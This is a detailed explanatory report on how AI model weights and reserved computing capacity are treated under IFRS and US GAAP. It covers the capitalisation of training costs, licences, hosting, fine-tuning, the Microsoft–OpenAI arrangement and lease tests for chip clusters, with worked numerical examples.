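If customers can take a copy of the weights and run it on their own machines, the developer capitalises only what it spends between technological feasibility and general release. It can show feasibility with a detailed program design or, failing that, a working model of the product. Developers don't write that kind of design for a set of weights, and they have spent most of the money by the time a working version exists. The developer would probably capitalise at most a small part of the post-training cost included in the $2,000 million.

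A model that customers reach only through the developer's servers normally falls under the separate rules for internal-use software. At present, the accounting firm Deloitte explains, a company must capitalise the costs of such software once it has completed the preliminary project stage (broadly, chosen what to build and how), management has committed the money, and management thinks the project will probably succeed. If a developer's weights are software of this kind, and it meets those conditions when it approves the final run, it could have to capitalise the whole run and the post-training, up to $800 million, compared with $650 million under IFRS. The internal-use rules have an exception for software used in a particular research project. This exception would probably cover a model used only to generate training data for the next model, and the developer would expense the cost.

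The FASB revised these rules in September 2025 with ASU 2025-06. Thomson Reuters' *FASB Unveils New Rules Streamlining Internal Software Accounting for Modern Development Methods* describes the revision as a move away from tracking costs phase by phase, which did not suit modern programming. Arguably, it did not suit model training either. Under the amended rules, according to RSM's *Accounting for software costs* (2025), a company starts to capitalise costs when management has authorised and committed the funding and it is probable that the company will finish the software and use it as intended, provided there is no "significant development uncertainty".

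A developer would have trouble meeting that proviso for a frontier model. Quantify's *ASU 2025-06*, a software vendor's guide, says the uncertainty can come from novel technology that the company hasn't yet got to work. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* explains that uncertainty also remains while a company hasn't identified the software's significant performance requirements or is still substantially revising them. EY's *FASB modernizes guidance on accounting for internal-use software* (2025) describes these requirements as what the company needs the software to do. A developer often finds out what a new model can do by training it, and then decides which products to build around it. On this reading, the uncertainty could last until late in post-training, and the developer would capitalise far less than $800 million. A modest update to an existing model might meet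 the proviso much earlier.

Crowe reports that the FASB expects little change for most types of software. But Crowe also finds the new wording similar to the feasibility test for software that customers run themselves, and companies capitalise very little under that test. So the amendment may matter more for frontier models than for the payroll systems and shopping apps that most companies build.

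Companies must apply the amendment in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027 but may adopt it earlier, so two American developers with similar models could use different tests during the transition. Schneider Downs' *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* notes that the amendment doesn't affect software for external use.

### What developers do in practice

MiniMax reports under IFRS, and the accounting policy in its annual report repeats the six criteria almost word for word. However, its balance sheet at the end of 2025 shows no capitalised development costs and has no line for intangible assets. Its research and development expense rose from $189.0 million in 2024 to $252.8 million in 2025, which the company attributes mainly to cloud services for training.

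MiniMax's *Financial Information*, part of a draft document for its Hong Kong listing, shows that the company charges the cost of training, fine-tuning and experimentation to research and development expense, and records the computing that answers customers' questions in cost of sales. The company also reports that its spending on cloud services for training was 460.8 per cent of revenue in 2024. Revenue was $30.5 million, so this spending was about $141 million, or three-quarters of that year's research and development expense. Readers can learn more about MiniMax's training compute from this percentage in the commentary than from the company's list of assets.

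Zhipu, another Chinese developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology and also uses IFRS. It spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and charged all of it against profit, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Its intangible assets stood at 51 million yuan at the end of the year, almost unchanged from the year before. Even if all of this were capitalised training cost, it would equal less than 2 per cent of the year's research and development expense. The company's spending has kept growing since, reaching 2.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

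Both companies publish the weights of some of their models, which limits what we can infer from their accounts about other developers. A developer that plans to publish its weights won't control them after release, so it has little reason to record an asset. However, MiniMax's policy on training costs makes no exception for the models it keeps to itself. A likelier explanation for the policy is that the company doesn't think it can demonstrate feasibility, or can't separate research from development, before most of the money is spent. It may also see no benefit in trying, since its investors care far more about growth and cash than about the size of its intangible assets.

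Those investors clearly thought MiniMax had something of value. At the end of 2025 the company had total assets of $1,088 million, of which $1,050 million was cash and similar investments. Its preferred shares, which it had to record as a liability at fair value until it listed, stood at $3,598 million. The gap reflects staff, brand and hopes for the future as well as the models, so it can't be used to work out the value of the weights. But hardly any of what it reflects was recorded as an asset.

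Other companies that use IFRS capitalise development costs on a large scale. Zetrix AI, a Malaysian technology group, added 1,030 million ringgit to its capitalised development costs in 2025, after 662 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. These amounts cover all its development projects, and AI models may account for only part of them or none. In 2024 it amortised 20 million ringgit, about 1 per cent of the cost on its books at the end of that year. That rate would be far too slow for model weights that go out of date in months.

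GMT Research's *Accounting Ratios*, a guide for investors, calls capitalising development spending a weakness of IFRS. Companies decide for themselves what to capitalise, when to start amortising and over how long, and the results vary widely between companies and sometimes between countries. GMT worries most about a company that suddenly capitalises more or lengthens the amortisation period, either of which raises reported profit. A developer under pressure to show a profit before a share sale would be tempted to do the same.

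The same guide reports that companies rarely capitalise development costs under US GAAP, the rules Anthropic uses. R&D World, a trade magazine, puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. American companies normally deduct spending under that heading from profit straight away, so a figure this large suggests that Anthropic treats most of the cost of its models this way. It may still capitalise some software.

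If Anthropic switched to IFRS and about a third of that spending qualified, as in the $2,000 million example, it would capitalise roughly $3.2 billion for those six months, before amortisation. The one-third share is only an illustration and, judging by MiniMax and Zhipu, the actual amount could well be zero.

### Why a purchased model is different

Suppose a larger company buys the developer from the example on 31 December. The developer's books show the weights at $433 million, or at nothing if it expensed everything. Under paragraphs 33 and 34 of IAS 38, the buyer must instead record the weights at fair value, the price they would fetch in an orderly sale on that day, whether or not the developer had recorded them. If valuers put this at $3,000 million, the weights appear on the buyer's balance sheet at that amount.

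An identical model that the buyer had trained itself might not appear on the balance sheet at all. To recognize an asset it made itself, a company has to show that benefits are probable and that it can measure the cost. When it acquires the same asset as part of a business, the standard treats both conditions as always met, provided the asset is identifiable. The reasoning is that the buyer's price already reflects the odds of success and that a real transaction gives accountants something to check, whereas nobody has negotiated a price for a model trained in-house.

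The buyer pays one price for the whole business, which weakens the check. Valuers then have to divide that price between weights, software, customer relationships and other assets, with goodwill as the remainder. To value the weights, they might estimate what it would cost to train an equivalent model, or forecast the cash that the weights will bring in. The forecast requires them to work out the weights' share of money that many assets earn together. Elsewhere, the IASB treats the need for such an estimate as a reason not to recognise an asset, but in an acquisition the uncertainty affects only the valuation.

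As a result, a group that buys its models can appear to have far more valuable AI on its balance sheet than one that builds better models itself. Acquisitions show up even in small accounts. A company can record goodwill only when it buys a business, and Knowledge Atlas Technology carries 39 million yuan of it, equal to more than three-quarters of the value of all its other intangible assets.

The same treatment applies to unfinished models. If a buyer acquires a developer midway through a training run, it records the unfinished weights at fair value, even though the developer may have expensed the full cost of training them so far. After the acquisition, the ordinary rules apply again, so the buyer expenses any further research on the model and adds development spending to the asset only if it meets the six criteria.

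US GAAP also requires a company that buys a whole business to record what it acquires at fair value, including unfinished research. The two sets of rules differ when the company buys only an unfinished model, without the staff and operations that would make the purchase a business. IFRS has the buyer record the weights at the price it paid, while US GAAP makes it expense that price immediately unless it has an alternative future use for the model beyond the project it bought it for.

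## Who records weights that are licensed, hosted or fine-tuned by someone else?

Most companies that use a frontier model do not buy it. Some pay to send it questions and others receive a copy of the weights, with many arrangements in between. Each party's accounting depends on which rights the contract transfers, so a company can have a complete copy of the weights on its machines without having an asset to record.

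### Access through an interface

Suppose an insurer pays a developer $12 million in advance for a year's use of a model. The insurer's software sends questions over the internet, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. In March 2019, the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered the same arrangement for ordinary software that a supplier runs in the cloud. The IASB reproduces the decision in its annotated text of IAS 38.

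The committee reasoned that the customer has a software asset at the start of the contract only if the contract contains a software lease or the customer otherwise gains control of software. To have a lease, the customer would need to decide how and for what purpose the software operates, but the supplier makes those decisions, for example when it updates the software or chooses the hardware that runs it. The customer also can't keep others from benefiting from the software. The committee therefore concluded that the customer is buying a service, and it made no exception for customers who connect over a dedicated line.

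This reasoning closely fits access to a model. The developer can update the model, move it to different chips, and sell the same answers to the insurer's competitors. The insurer expenses the fee over the year. After three months it still has a $9 million prepayment as an asset, but this is a claim to nine more months of service, not to the model. The developer keeps any carrying amount it had for the weights and records a liability for the service it still owes.

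US GAAP has a more mechanical test. A customer of hosted software has a licence if the contract lets it take possession of the software without a significant penalty, and it could feasibly run the software itself or have another company do so. Customers who only send questions to a model also fail this test. A customer that is entitled to a copy of the weights but hasn't asked for one could already have a licence under US GAAP, while under IFRS it would still have to show that it controls an asset.

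### Weights on somebody else's servers

Many developers rent the servers that run their models, so a cloud provider holds the weights in its data centres. Paragraph 4.25 of the IASB's Conceptual Framework treats such a resource as the principal's (here the developer's), like goods stored in an agent's warehouse. If the agent has to pass the resource on to a third party, that obligation is not the agent's liability either.

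A cloud provider that only sells storage and computing may not strictly be an agent, but the developer should still be treated as controlling the weights, because it decides which version of the model runs, who may use it and when the provider must delete it. The provider records its servers, and the developer records the weights if it capitalised any of their cost. Whether the developer also has a lease of the servers is a separate question.

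A hosting provider's engineers may be able to copy the weights, but the provider has no right to use them and so doesn't control them. The developer's control still depends on encryption and on the provider's promise not to access them. If the contract let the provider use the weights in its own products, the provider would have a licence as well as custody.

Cloud providers also sell other developers' models to their own customers. On its fourth-quarter earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced a partnership to bring models from the French developer Mistral to its Sovereign Cloud. Customers will be able to run them in the public cloud, in environments they control, or on fully disconnected sites.

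In the public cloud, Microsoft holds the weights but Mistral keeps control of them, unless their contract gives Microsoft wider rights. A disconnected site can't send queries elsewhere, so it needs its own copy of the weights, which nobody can update or withdraw remotely. The customer decides when to run that copy and for what purpose, so the arrangement looks much more like a licence than a service. If Mistral has already published the model's weights, none of the three parties controls them, and the customer is paying for hosting and support.

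A company that sells another developer's model also has to decide how much revenue to report. Suppose a customer pays $100, of which $80 goes to the developer. Under IFRS 15, the revenue standard, the seller reports the full $100 if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its $20 commission if it arranges the sale. Setting the price and being responsible for the quality of the service both suggest that the seller controls it. But this test concerns the service of answering questions, so a seller that reports $100 may not control the weights.

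### A licence that comes with a copy

Suppose a bank pays $90 million for a copy of the weights, which it may run on its own machines for three years but may not resell or publish. The developer can still license the same weights to others.

The IASB says that rights to use intellectual property can be assets, and that in principle each right is a separate asset. It gives the example of a company that controls a share in a property but not the whole property, so its asset is the share. Similarly, the bank controls its licence, because it decides when and how to use the model under that licence and nobody else can use the licence in its place. The developer controls the model, because it can change it, use it and license it to others.

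The bank therefore records an intangible asset of $90 million and amortises it at $30 million a year. It doesn't have to meet the six criteria for development costs, because IAS 38 always treats the benefits as probable when a company buys an intangible asset, whether separately or as part of a business.

If two other banks buy the same licence, the three banks together record $270 million for rights to one model. The developer may record nothing for the model if it expensed its training costs. This is consistent with the rule that only one party can control a resource, because the model and each of the three licences are separate resources.

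The licence resembles the van lease, but the bank will probably not account for it under IFRS 16. Paragraph 6 of IAS 38 excludes licences for films, plays, manuscripts, patents, copyrights and similar items from the leasing standard. Weights may not belong on this list, because the law protects them mainly as trade secrets. IFRS 16 lets lessees choose whether to apply the standard to intangible assets outside the list. The US GAAP leasing standard excludes all intangible assets.

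The form of payment can matter more than the choice of standard. Suppose the bank pays no fixed fee, only a royalty for each million words the model generates. In 2016 the Interpretations Committee examined asset purchases whose price depends on what the buyer does later. It found that companies accounted for them in very different ways. The Committee could not agree on whether the buyer has a liability from the start or only once it takes the action that triggers payment. A bank that took the second view would record almost nothing for the licence, even though it had the same copy and rights as a bank that paid $90 million.

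The developer accounts for the licence under IFRS 15, which distinguishes a right to use intellectual property from a right to access it. A right to use gives the customer the intellectual property as it exists when the licence begins, and the developer records the revenue at that point. A staff paper for the FASB and IASB (2014) explains that a right to access gives the customer the intellectual property as it exists throughout the licence period, and the developer spreads the revenue over that period. A licence gives a right to access only if it meets certain conditions. One of them, according to *Revenue from Licensing of Intellectual Property (IFRS 15)*, is that the customer can reasonably expect the licensor to do things that significantly affect the intellectual property. A football club's logo is a typical case, because its value depends on how the club performs.

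The weights work equally well whatever the developer does after delivery, so the bank most likely has a right to use them, and the developer records $90 million of revenue on delivery. If the developer has also promised the bank its next two models, those are probably separate deliveries, and the developer records part of the $90 million only when it delivers them. If the bank pays royalties, the developer generally records them as the bank uses the model.

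A company with a "right to access" under IFRS 15 has a licence. The insurer that sends questions to a model has access only in the everyday sense, without a licence to the weights.

The customer does not gain control of the model in either case. According to the IASB's *Licensing* (2020), the boards' 2011 draft of the revenue standard described a licence as a right to use intellectual property but not to own it. The developer can therefore record all the revenue on delivery, as it would for a sale, and still keep the weights on its balance sheet.

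An IASB staff paper reports that the licensing guidance under IFRS and US GAAP was largely the same when the boards issued it in 2014. The wording has since diverged, but under both, a developer would normally record revenue from licensing a finished model on delivery. The timing may differ for renewals. If the bank extends its licence early, a developer that uses US GAAP can't record the renewal revenue until the extension begins, whereas IFRS has no explicit rule on this. The staff recommended that the IASB not change its treatment of renewals.

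### Exclusive licences and outright sales

An exclusive licence also lets the licensee keep others out, within the licence's terms. Suppose a hospital group buys the sole right to use a model in medicine for two years. The group controls that right, and the developer controls every other use of the model. Under paragraph 4.50 of the Framework, when a company transfers part of an asset, the transferred and retained parts may become separate units of account. A developer that had capitalised the weights might therefore have to remove some of their carrying amount.

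The licence could also cover every use and exclude even the developer, which would keep title but could no longer run the model or let anyone else do so. Accountants have to report the substance of a contract, and this one gives the licensee most of what an owner would have. When a five-year exclusive licence ends, the developer gets back a model that is years out of date, whereas a landlord whose five-year lease ends gets back a building that is still useful. An exclusive licence to all uses that outlasts the model's useful life is therefore hard to distinguish from a sale.

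In an outright sale, the buyer records the price plus any direct cost of preparing the model for use. The seller removes the weights from its balance sheet and records a gain or loss. Delivering the file doesn't complete the sale if the seller keeps its own copies and the right to use them. The buyer then can't stop the seller from benefiting from the model and has bought something closer to a non-exclusive licence.

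Some companies might train models to sell them. Under paragraph 3 of IAS 38, intangible assets that a company holds for sale in the ordinary course of business are inventory, so different rules apply to any weights it hasn't sold yet.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has published more about its licence to OpenAI's models than is usual for such a licence. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, were to end by 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use also count as research. Microsoft kept its rights to the weights, architecture, and running and fine-tuning code of other models, which the terms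 do not treat as research.

The licence was exclusive at first. When OpenAI later announced new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that this did not change the October terms. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, which allows OpenAI to share its technology with other companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The April announcement does not repeat the October definitions, but it is reasonable to assume that they still apply.

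Microsoft can clearly do more with OpenAI's models than the insurer that sends questions to a model. On its third-quarter earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to make its products cheaper to run. It later reported that its own Maia 200 chips run OpenAI's models. In its 2019 decision, the Interpretations Committee gave hardware as an example of what an ordinary cloud customer lets the supplier choose. Microsoft appears to choose the hardware itself, at least for its own products.

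But OpenAI decides what to train, and since April it has been free to license its models to others. OpenAI therefore controls the models and Microsoft controls a licence to them. This was probably true even while the licence was exclusive, because OpenAI kept using the models in its own products.

The value of the licence is hard to establish. Any model that exists today will be out of date long before 2032, so most of the value probably lies in models that OpenAI hasn't trained yet. The announcements also don't include a separate price for the licence. If part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI paid for it, an accountant would have to split the investment between the shares and the licence.

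Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), which follows US GAAP, shows intangible assets of $18.6 billion at the end of June. None of the four categories listed names the OpenAI licence. The licence would most naturally belong with technology-based or contract-based assets, which together came to $5.1 billion. Much of that is likely to be technology from companies that Microsoft bought, such as the games publisher Activision Blizzard, so the amount recorded for the licence is probably well below $5.1 billion and may be zero.

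Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI doesn't put OpenAI's weights on Microsoft's balance sheet either. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and uses the equity method, which records a stake as a single investment and leaves out the other company's individual assets. Microsoft's equity-method investments totaled $12.0 billion in June, although in October 2025 Microsoft valued its OpenAI stake alone at about $135 billion. IFRS also uses the equity method for stakes that give significant influence without control.

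Microsoft's shareholding makes OpenAI a related party, so Microsoft has to report its dealings with the company. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of the year. A company with the same licence but no shares might not have to publish either figure.

### Fine-tuned weights

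Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents. This can change all the weights. A cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, often less than a hundredth of the model's size, which the server combines with the original weights whenever the model runs.

In March 2021 the Interpretations Committee considered customers who adapt a supplier's cloud software. In the IASB's text of the decision, configuration means setting switches or defining "values or parameters" in the existing code, while customisation means changing the code or adding to it. AI researchers also call weights parameters, so on a literal reading fine-tuning is configuration. But fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, and customisation typically adds new functions.

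Whichever label applies, the customer has an asset only if the work creates something that is separate from the supplier's software and that the customer controls. The committee thought the work often would not do this, but it accepted that additional code could sometimes qualify.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service and can't download the result. If the fine-tuning changes all the weights, the insurer's contribution is mixed into the developer's model, and the insurer will almost certainly have to expense the cost.

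The insurer has a better case with an add-on file, which resembles the committee's additional code. If the contract reserves the file for the insurer, nobody else can benefit from it. The file is also identifiable because it arises from a contract, even if nobody would buy it. But it does nothing without the original weights, which the developer may withdraw. The insurer could plausibly claim control if it has a guarantee that the model will stay available for three years, but not if the developer can retire the model at short notice. If the insurer controls the file, the developer that stores it is only a custodian.

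If there is no asset, the timing of the expense depends on who does the work and whether it is distinct from access to the model. Suppose the fine-tuning costs $3 million and the insurer has three years of access. If an outside consultant does the work, or the developer does it as a service distinct from access, the insurer expenses the $3 million when the work is done. If the developer's work is not distinct from access, the insurer spreads the cost over the three years and has a prepayment of $2 million after the first year. Under US GAAP, customers capitalise many of the costs of setting up hosted software even when the contract is for a service, so an American insurer might show an asset of about $2 million after the first year in all three cases.

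If the bank with its own licensed copy fine-tunes the model before putting it into use, it can add the cost to the $90 million as part of preparing the asset. It would normally expense later rounds of fine-tuning because, under paragraph 20 of IAS 38, companies only rarely add later spending to an existing intangible asset. Whether the bank controls its improvements as a separate asset depends on the licence. If it has to hand them to the developer, which may pass them on to other customers, it can't stop others from using them.

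A company that fine-tunes published weights and keeps the result secret has the strongest claim to control. Nobody controls the original weights, but the company controls the new ones and doesn't depend on a developer to run them. It can capitalise only the part of its own spending that meets the six criteria. A model that gets nearly all its abilities from somebody else's training run could therefore appear in the company's accounts at a few hundred thousand dollars.

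### Where the copies are

IAS 38 does not require companies to disclose where they keep copies of an intangible asset. Geographic figures don't show this either. Microsoft reports long-lived assets of $300.4 billion in the United States and $175.2 billion in other countries, but it assigns them by the location of the company that legally controls them, which may not be where the servers are.

The table assumes that the developer has not published the weights.

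| Arrangement | Developer's books under IFRS | Other party's books under IFRS | Could a reader tell where copies of the weights are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Any capitalised cost of the weights; revenue as it provides the service | An expense, plus a prepayment if it paid in advance | No |
| Weights on a cloud provider's servers | Any capitalised cost of the weights | The servers, but not the weights | No, unless the notes name the provider |
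| Non-exclusive licence with a copy | Any capitalised cost of the weights; usually revenue on delivery | A licence at cost, which may be close to zero if it pays royalties | Only if the notes describe the licence and mention the copy |
| Exclusive licence | As above, but part or all of the carrying amount may go | A licence at cost, or the weights themselves if the licence amounts to a sale | Only if the notes describe the licence and mention the copy |
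| Outright sale | No weights; a gain or loss | The weights at the purchase price | The buyer presumably has one, but its accounts need not say where |
| Add-on file on the developer's servers | Any capitalised cost of the original weights | Usually an expense; occasionally an asset for the file | No |
| Fine-tuned copy on the customer's servers | Any capitalised cost of the original weights | The licence, including fine-tuning costs from before first use | Only if the notes describe the licence and mention the copy |

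## When does reserved compute become an asset of the developer?

A developer that stores its weights with a cloud provider uses the provider's servers, and it often also rents the chips that trained the weights. Recording an asset for these machines depends on whether the developer's contract contains a lease, like the bakery's contract for its van, or only provides a service, like the courier's deliveries. KPMG's handbook *IFRS 16* (2026) therefore calls the definition of a lease "a de facto on/off-balance sheet test" for customers.

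Under paragraph 9 of the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, a contract contains a lease if the customer pays to control the use of a particular asset for a period of time. Paragraphs B9 to B31 explain that this requires an identified asset, which the supplier is not free to replace with another. The customer must also have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset and the right to direct its use.

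### Which machines?

A contract usually identifies an asset by naming it, for example with a serial number. It can also identify one implicitly, if the supplier has only one asset that could fulfill the contract. KPMG's example is a power plant that supplies a remote factory with no connection to the grid. Similarly, if a developer reserves 50,000 of the newest chips, wired together as a single cluster, the supplier may have only one such cluster.

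Part of an asset counts as an identified asset if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* apply this to a fibre-optic cable between Hong Kong and Tokyo. One customer gets three particular fibres for 15 years, connects its own equipment to both ends and decides what data to send, so its contract is a lease. Another customer gets the same capacity, but the supplier chooses which of the cable's 15 fibres carry its data, so that contract is for a service.

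A share that isn't physically distinct can still qualify as an identified asset if it amounts to substantially all of the asset's capacity. The standard gives no percentage for "substantially all". In KPMG's examples, a customer with the right to 60 per cent of an undivided gas tank has no identified asset, while a customer with three of the five rooms in a warehouse, also 60 per cent of the space, has one.

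A whole server or row of servers is physically distinct, but a reserved tenth of a cluster's computing power is not if the supplier decides from minute to minute which chips provide it.

### Can the supplier swap them?

A contract that lists every serial number still has no identified asset if the supplier has a substantive right to substitute other hardware. Under paragraph B14, the right is substantive only if the supplier has the practical ability to substitute hardware throughout the period of use and expects the benefits of doing so to exceed the costs.

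The IFRS Foundation illustrates this with rail freight. If a customer gets ten specified rail cars for five years, keeps them at its own premises and decides what they carry, it has a lease. If the carrier only promises to move as many goods as ten cars would carry, and can use any car from a large pool in its own yard, the customer is buying a service. A cloud provider with a huge stock of identical chips resembles the carrier with the large pool. It can move a customer's work to another server to use idle capacity or to empty a building for repairs, and these moves may save it money.

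However, several rules make it hard for a supplier's substitution right to count as substantive. A right that starts only on a certain date or after a certain event is not substantive. A right to replace hardware that breaks down, or to install a technical upgrade that becomes available, doesn't prevent a lease. The company also has to ignore events that seem unlikely when the contract begins, including the arrival of technology that is not yet substantially developed, so the chance that a supplier might one day profit from installing chips still in early design doesn't count. If the customer can't readily tell whether the supplier's right is substantive, it must presume that it isn't.

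In 2023 the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered a ten-year contract for 100 electric bus batteries. The supplier could replace a battery at any time, but didn't expect to gain from doing so until the battery had been in use for three years. Because the supplier would not gain from replacement throughout the contract, the committee concluded that this right to replace batteries was not substantive. It said that customers face "a high hurdle" if they want to argue that a contract has no identified asset.

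The committee assessed each battery separately because each one was useful on its own in a bus. Chips in a training cluster depend on one another much more, so it probably makes sense to assess the cluster, or a large block of it, as one asset. To substitute that asset, the supplier would have to move the developer to another whole cluster, which is much harder than replacing a server.

A shortage of chips also makes a lease more likely. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, a law firm's guide to renting AI chips, reports that demand exceeds supply. A supplier that has no comparable cluster to spare and can't get one within a reasonable time has no practical way to replace the one the customer is using. The customer assesses whether the contract contains a lease when it begins, and reassesses only if the terms change, so a contract judged to be a lease during a shortage remains one even if chips later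 become plentiful.

### Who gets the benefits, and who decides?

The simplest way for a developer to obtain substantially all the economic benefits from the machines is to have exclusive use of them. The benefits include anything it could earn by subletting them. A developer that pays its supplier a share of its revenue from the machines still meets this requirement, because IFRS 16 treats that share as a benefit the developer receives and then pays to the supplier.

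A customer directs the use of an asset if it can change how and for what purpose the asset is used during the contract. For a cluster, the relevant decisions are which models to train or run, when, and how much of the cluster to use. Operating and maintaining the machines normally doesn't count, even if it is essential, so a developer can lease a cluster that its own staff never operate or maintain.

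The IFRS Foundation illustrates the difference between a lease and a purchase of power with two power plants, each operated by its owner and selling all its power to a single customer. The first customer tells the owner when to produce power and how much, so it has a lease. The second customer had no part in designing the plant, and its contract fixes the quantities and times in advance, so it is buying power as any other customer would.

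A 2026 Interpretations Committee decision also supports treating a dedicated cluster as a lease. According to KPMG, the case involved a large battery that stayed with its owner, who operated it only on the instructions of a customer with rights to all its capacity. The committee concluded that the customer had the right to substantially all the economic benefits, even though the owner made all the trades in the electricity market and passed the cash on to the customer.

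The location of the machines does not determine whether the customer has a lease. In one of the IFRS Foundation's examples, a telecoms company installs servers at a customer's premises but decides how to use them to carry data, so the customer has no lease. In another, an IT company supplies one identified server for three years, the customer decides what to store on it, and the contract is a lease.

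Restrictions that protect the supplier or keep it within the law only define the scope of the customer's right. In another example, the customer has a lease of a ship even though it is not allowed to sail it into waters with a high risk of piracy. A&O Shearman reports that export controls are leading suppliers of AI chips to ask more often for undertakings about who will use the chips and for what. A developer barred from serving certain foreign companies can still direct the use of its cluster.

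### Four ways to get computing capacity

According to PwC's *TMT insights* (2026), a quarterly review for technology and media companies, compute commitments increasingly cover long periods, and companies rely on contracts for access rather than buying capacity as they need it. These contracts take many forms, and their names do not reliably indicate how to account for them.

A developer renting chips on demand might ask for 1,000 chips for an afternoon, and the supplier's software assigns whichever ones are available. The developer records an expense because the supplier can easily substitute other chips and gains from being able to do so. The developer could instead record an asset if it had a named block of servers every night for three years and the supplier couldn't swap them. It wouldn't matter that other customers used the same servers during the day, because the period of use can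 consist of separate stretches of time.

Reserved cloud instances are harder to classify because the developer commits for longer. An instance is a virtual computer that runs on all or part of a server. A developer might reserve 10,000 of them for three years at a fixed price. The provider guarantees their number and type but normally still chooses the servers, as with the share of the fibre-optic cable. The contract is therefore usually for a service, however firm the commitment. It would be a lease if the provider set aside particular servers for the developer, couldn't gain by substituting others, and let the developer direct their use.

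A dedicated cluster run by the supplier is probably a lease. Suppose the supplier builds a cluster for one developer, keeps it in its own data centre and handles power, cooling and repairs for five years. The developer has exclusive use and decides which jobs to run. A&O Shearman lists hardware customisation among the points customers negotiate. The more a supplier adapts a cluster to one customer, the less it can gain by substituting another cluster.

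Three kinds of terms could turn this lease into a service. The supplier might have several similar clusters and profit from moving the developer between them. It might be allowed to sell a large part of the cluster's time to other customers and keep the proceeds. Or the developer might order one training run, with the data, method and schedule fixed in advance, and leave the supplier to carry it out. This contract would resemble the IFRS Foundation's example of a customer that hires a particular ship, with its owner's crew, to take a specified cargo from Rotterdam to Sydney on set dates. The customer's cargo fills the ship, but the customer has no lease because the contract leaves it no decisions about how the ship is used.

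The clearest example of a lease is a developer renting a whole data centre and installing its own chips. The contract would be for a service if the landlord promised only a certain amount of space and power somewhere on a large campus, and could cheaply move the developer around. In an IFRS Foundation example of such a service, an airport can move a coffee company's portable kiosk to any of several boarding areas. Racks of AI chips are much harder to move than a kiosk, so few landlords would gain from moving them. When the developer leases the whole data centre, its right-of-use asset represents the building with its power and cooling. The developer records the chips separately as its own equipment.

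Many of these contracts combine a lease with services. KPMG's *Demystifying data centre accounting* (2025) gives cleaning and maintenance as examples and notes that landlords have to account for them separately. A tenant can either divide the price between the lease and the services according to what each would cost on its own, or treat everything as part of the lease, which gives it a larger asset. Two developers with identical contracts could therefore report different amounts.

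### Before the chips arrive

Under IFRS 16, a developer assesses whether a contract contains a lease when it signs the contract, but it records the lease asset and liability only at the commencement date, when the supplier makes the cluster available. If a developer signs a multi-billion-dollar lease in 2026 for a cluster that the supplier will deliver in 2028, neither the asset nor the liability will appear on its balance sheet for two years.

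A reservation of compute for later use is an executory contract under paragraphs 4.56 to 4.58 of the IASB's Conceptual Framework, so it normally stays off the balance sheet. Under paragraph 4.58, this changes to the extent that either side performs. If the developer pays a $500 million deposit in 2026 for compute it will lease from 2028, it records a prepayment of that amount, which becomes part of the right-of-use asset when the lease begins. The rest of the contract stays off the balance sheet until then.

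A loss-making contract is an exception. If the price of computing collapsed before 2028 and the developer could no longer earn enough from the cluster to cover the contract's unavoidable costs, it would have to record a liability straight away. The expected loss could then be the first amount to appear on the balance sheet for a large reservation.

Large clusters often arrive in stages. If the developer can use the first 25,000 chips without the rest, those chips are probably covered by a separate lease that begins when the supplier hands them over. If the chips are unusable until the whole network is complete, the lease probably doesn't begin until then.

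Some leases stay off the balance sheet even after they begin. A company may choose to expense a lease of 12 months or less if it has no option to buy the asset. It must make this choice for a whole class of assets rather than contract by contract. The lease term includes any extension the company is reasonably certain to use, so a developer that rents a cluster for 11 months with an option to renew may have a much longer lease if moving its work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. A second exemption covers low-value assets, such as laptops and office furniture, but not AI chips. The IFRS Foundation rules it out even for cheap storage modules inside a server, because they depend on the rest of the machine.

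### How one contract can produce very different figures

Take a five-year lease of a dedicated cluster, with a payment of $1,000 million at the end of each year. When the lease begins, the developer records a liability equal to the present value of the payments. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, the first payment is worth $935 million today and the fifth $713 million. In total:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1 - 1.07^{-5}}{0.07} \approx 4{,}100$$

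The developer therefore records a liability of about $4,100 million and a right-of-use asset of similar size. The asset would be larger if the developer had paid a deposit or incurred costs to obtain the lease.

If 40 per cent of each payment depends on how much the developer uses the cluster, the developer includes only the fixed $600 million a year in the liability, which falls to about $2,460 million. This holds even if the developer is almost certain to use the cluster fully, because it could in principle avoid the variable payments by using the cluster less. It expenses the variable payments as it uses the chips, although it could still capitalise those for a qualifying training run as part of the cost of the weights.

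If the developer pays by the hour but owes at least $1,000 million a year, that minimum is fixed in substance and the liability is again $4,100 million. With no minimum, the liability is zero. In an example from KPMG, a company leases a solar farm and has to buy all the farm's electricity for 20 years at a set price per unit. The company records no liability because each payment depends on how much electricity the farm produces.

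In every row of the table, the developer expects to pay $1,000 million a year for the same cluster.

| Terms | Right-of-use asset when the contract is signed | Right-of-use asset once the cluster is available |
|---|---|---|
| All payments are fixed | None | $4,100 million |
| A quarter of each fixed payment is for services, which the developer separates | None | $3,075 million |
| 40 per cent of each payment depends on usage | None | $2,460 million |
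| All payments depend on usage, with no minimum | None | None |
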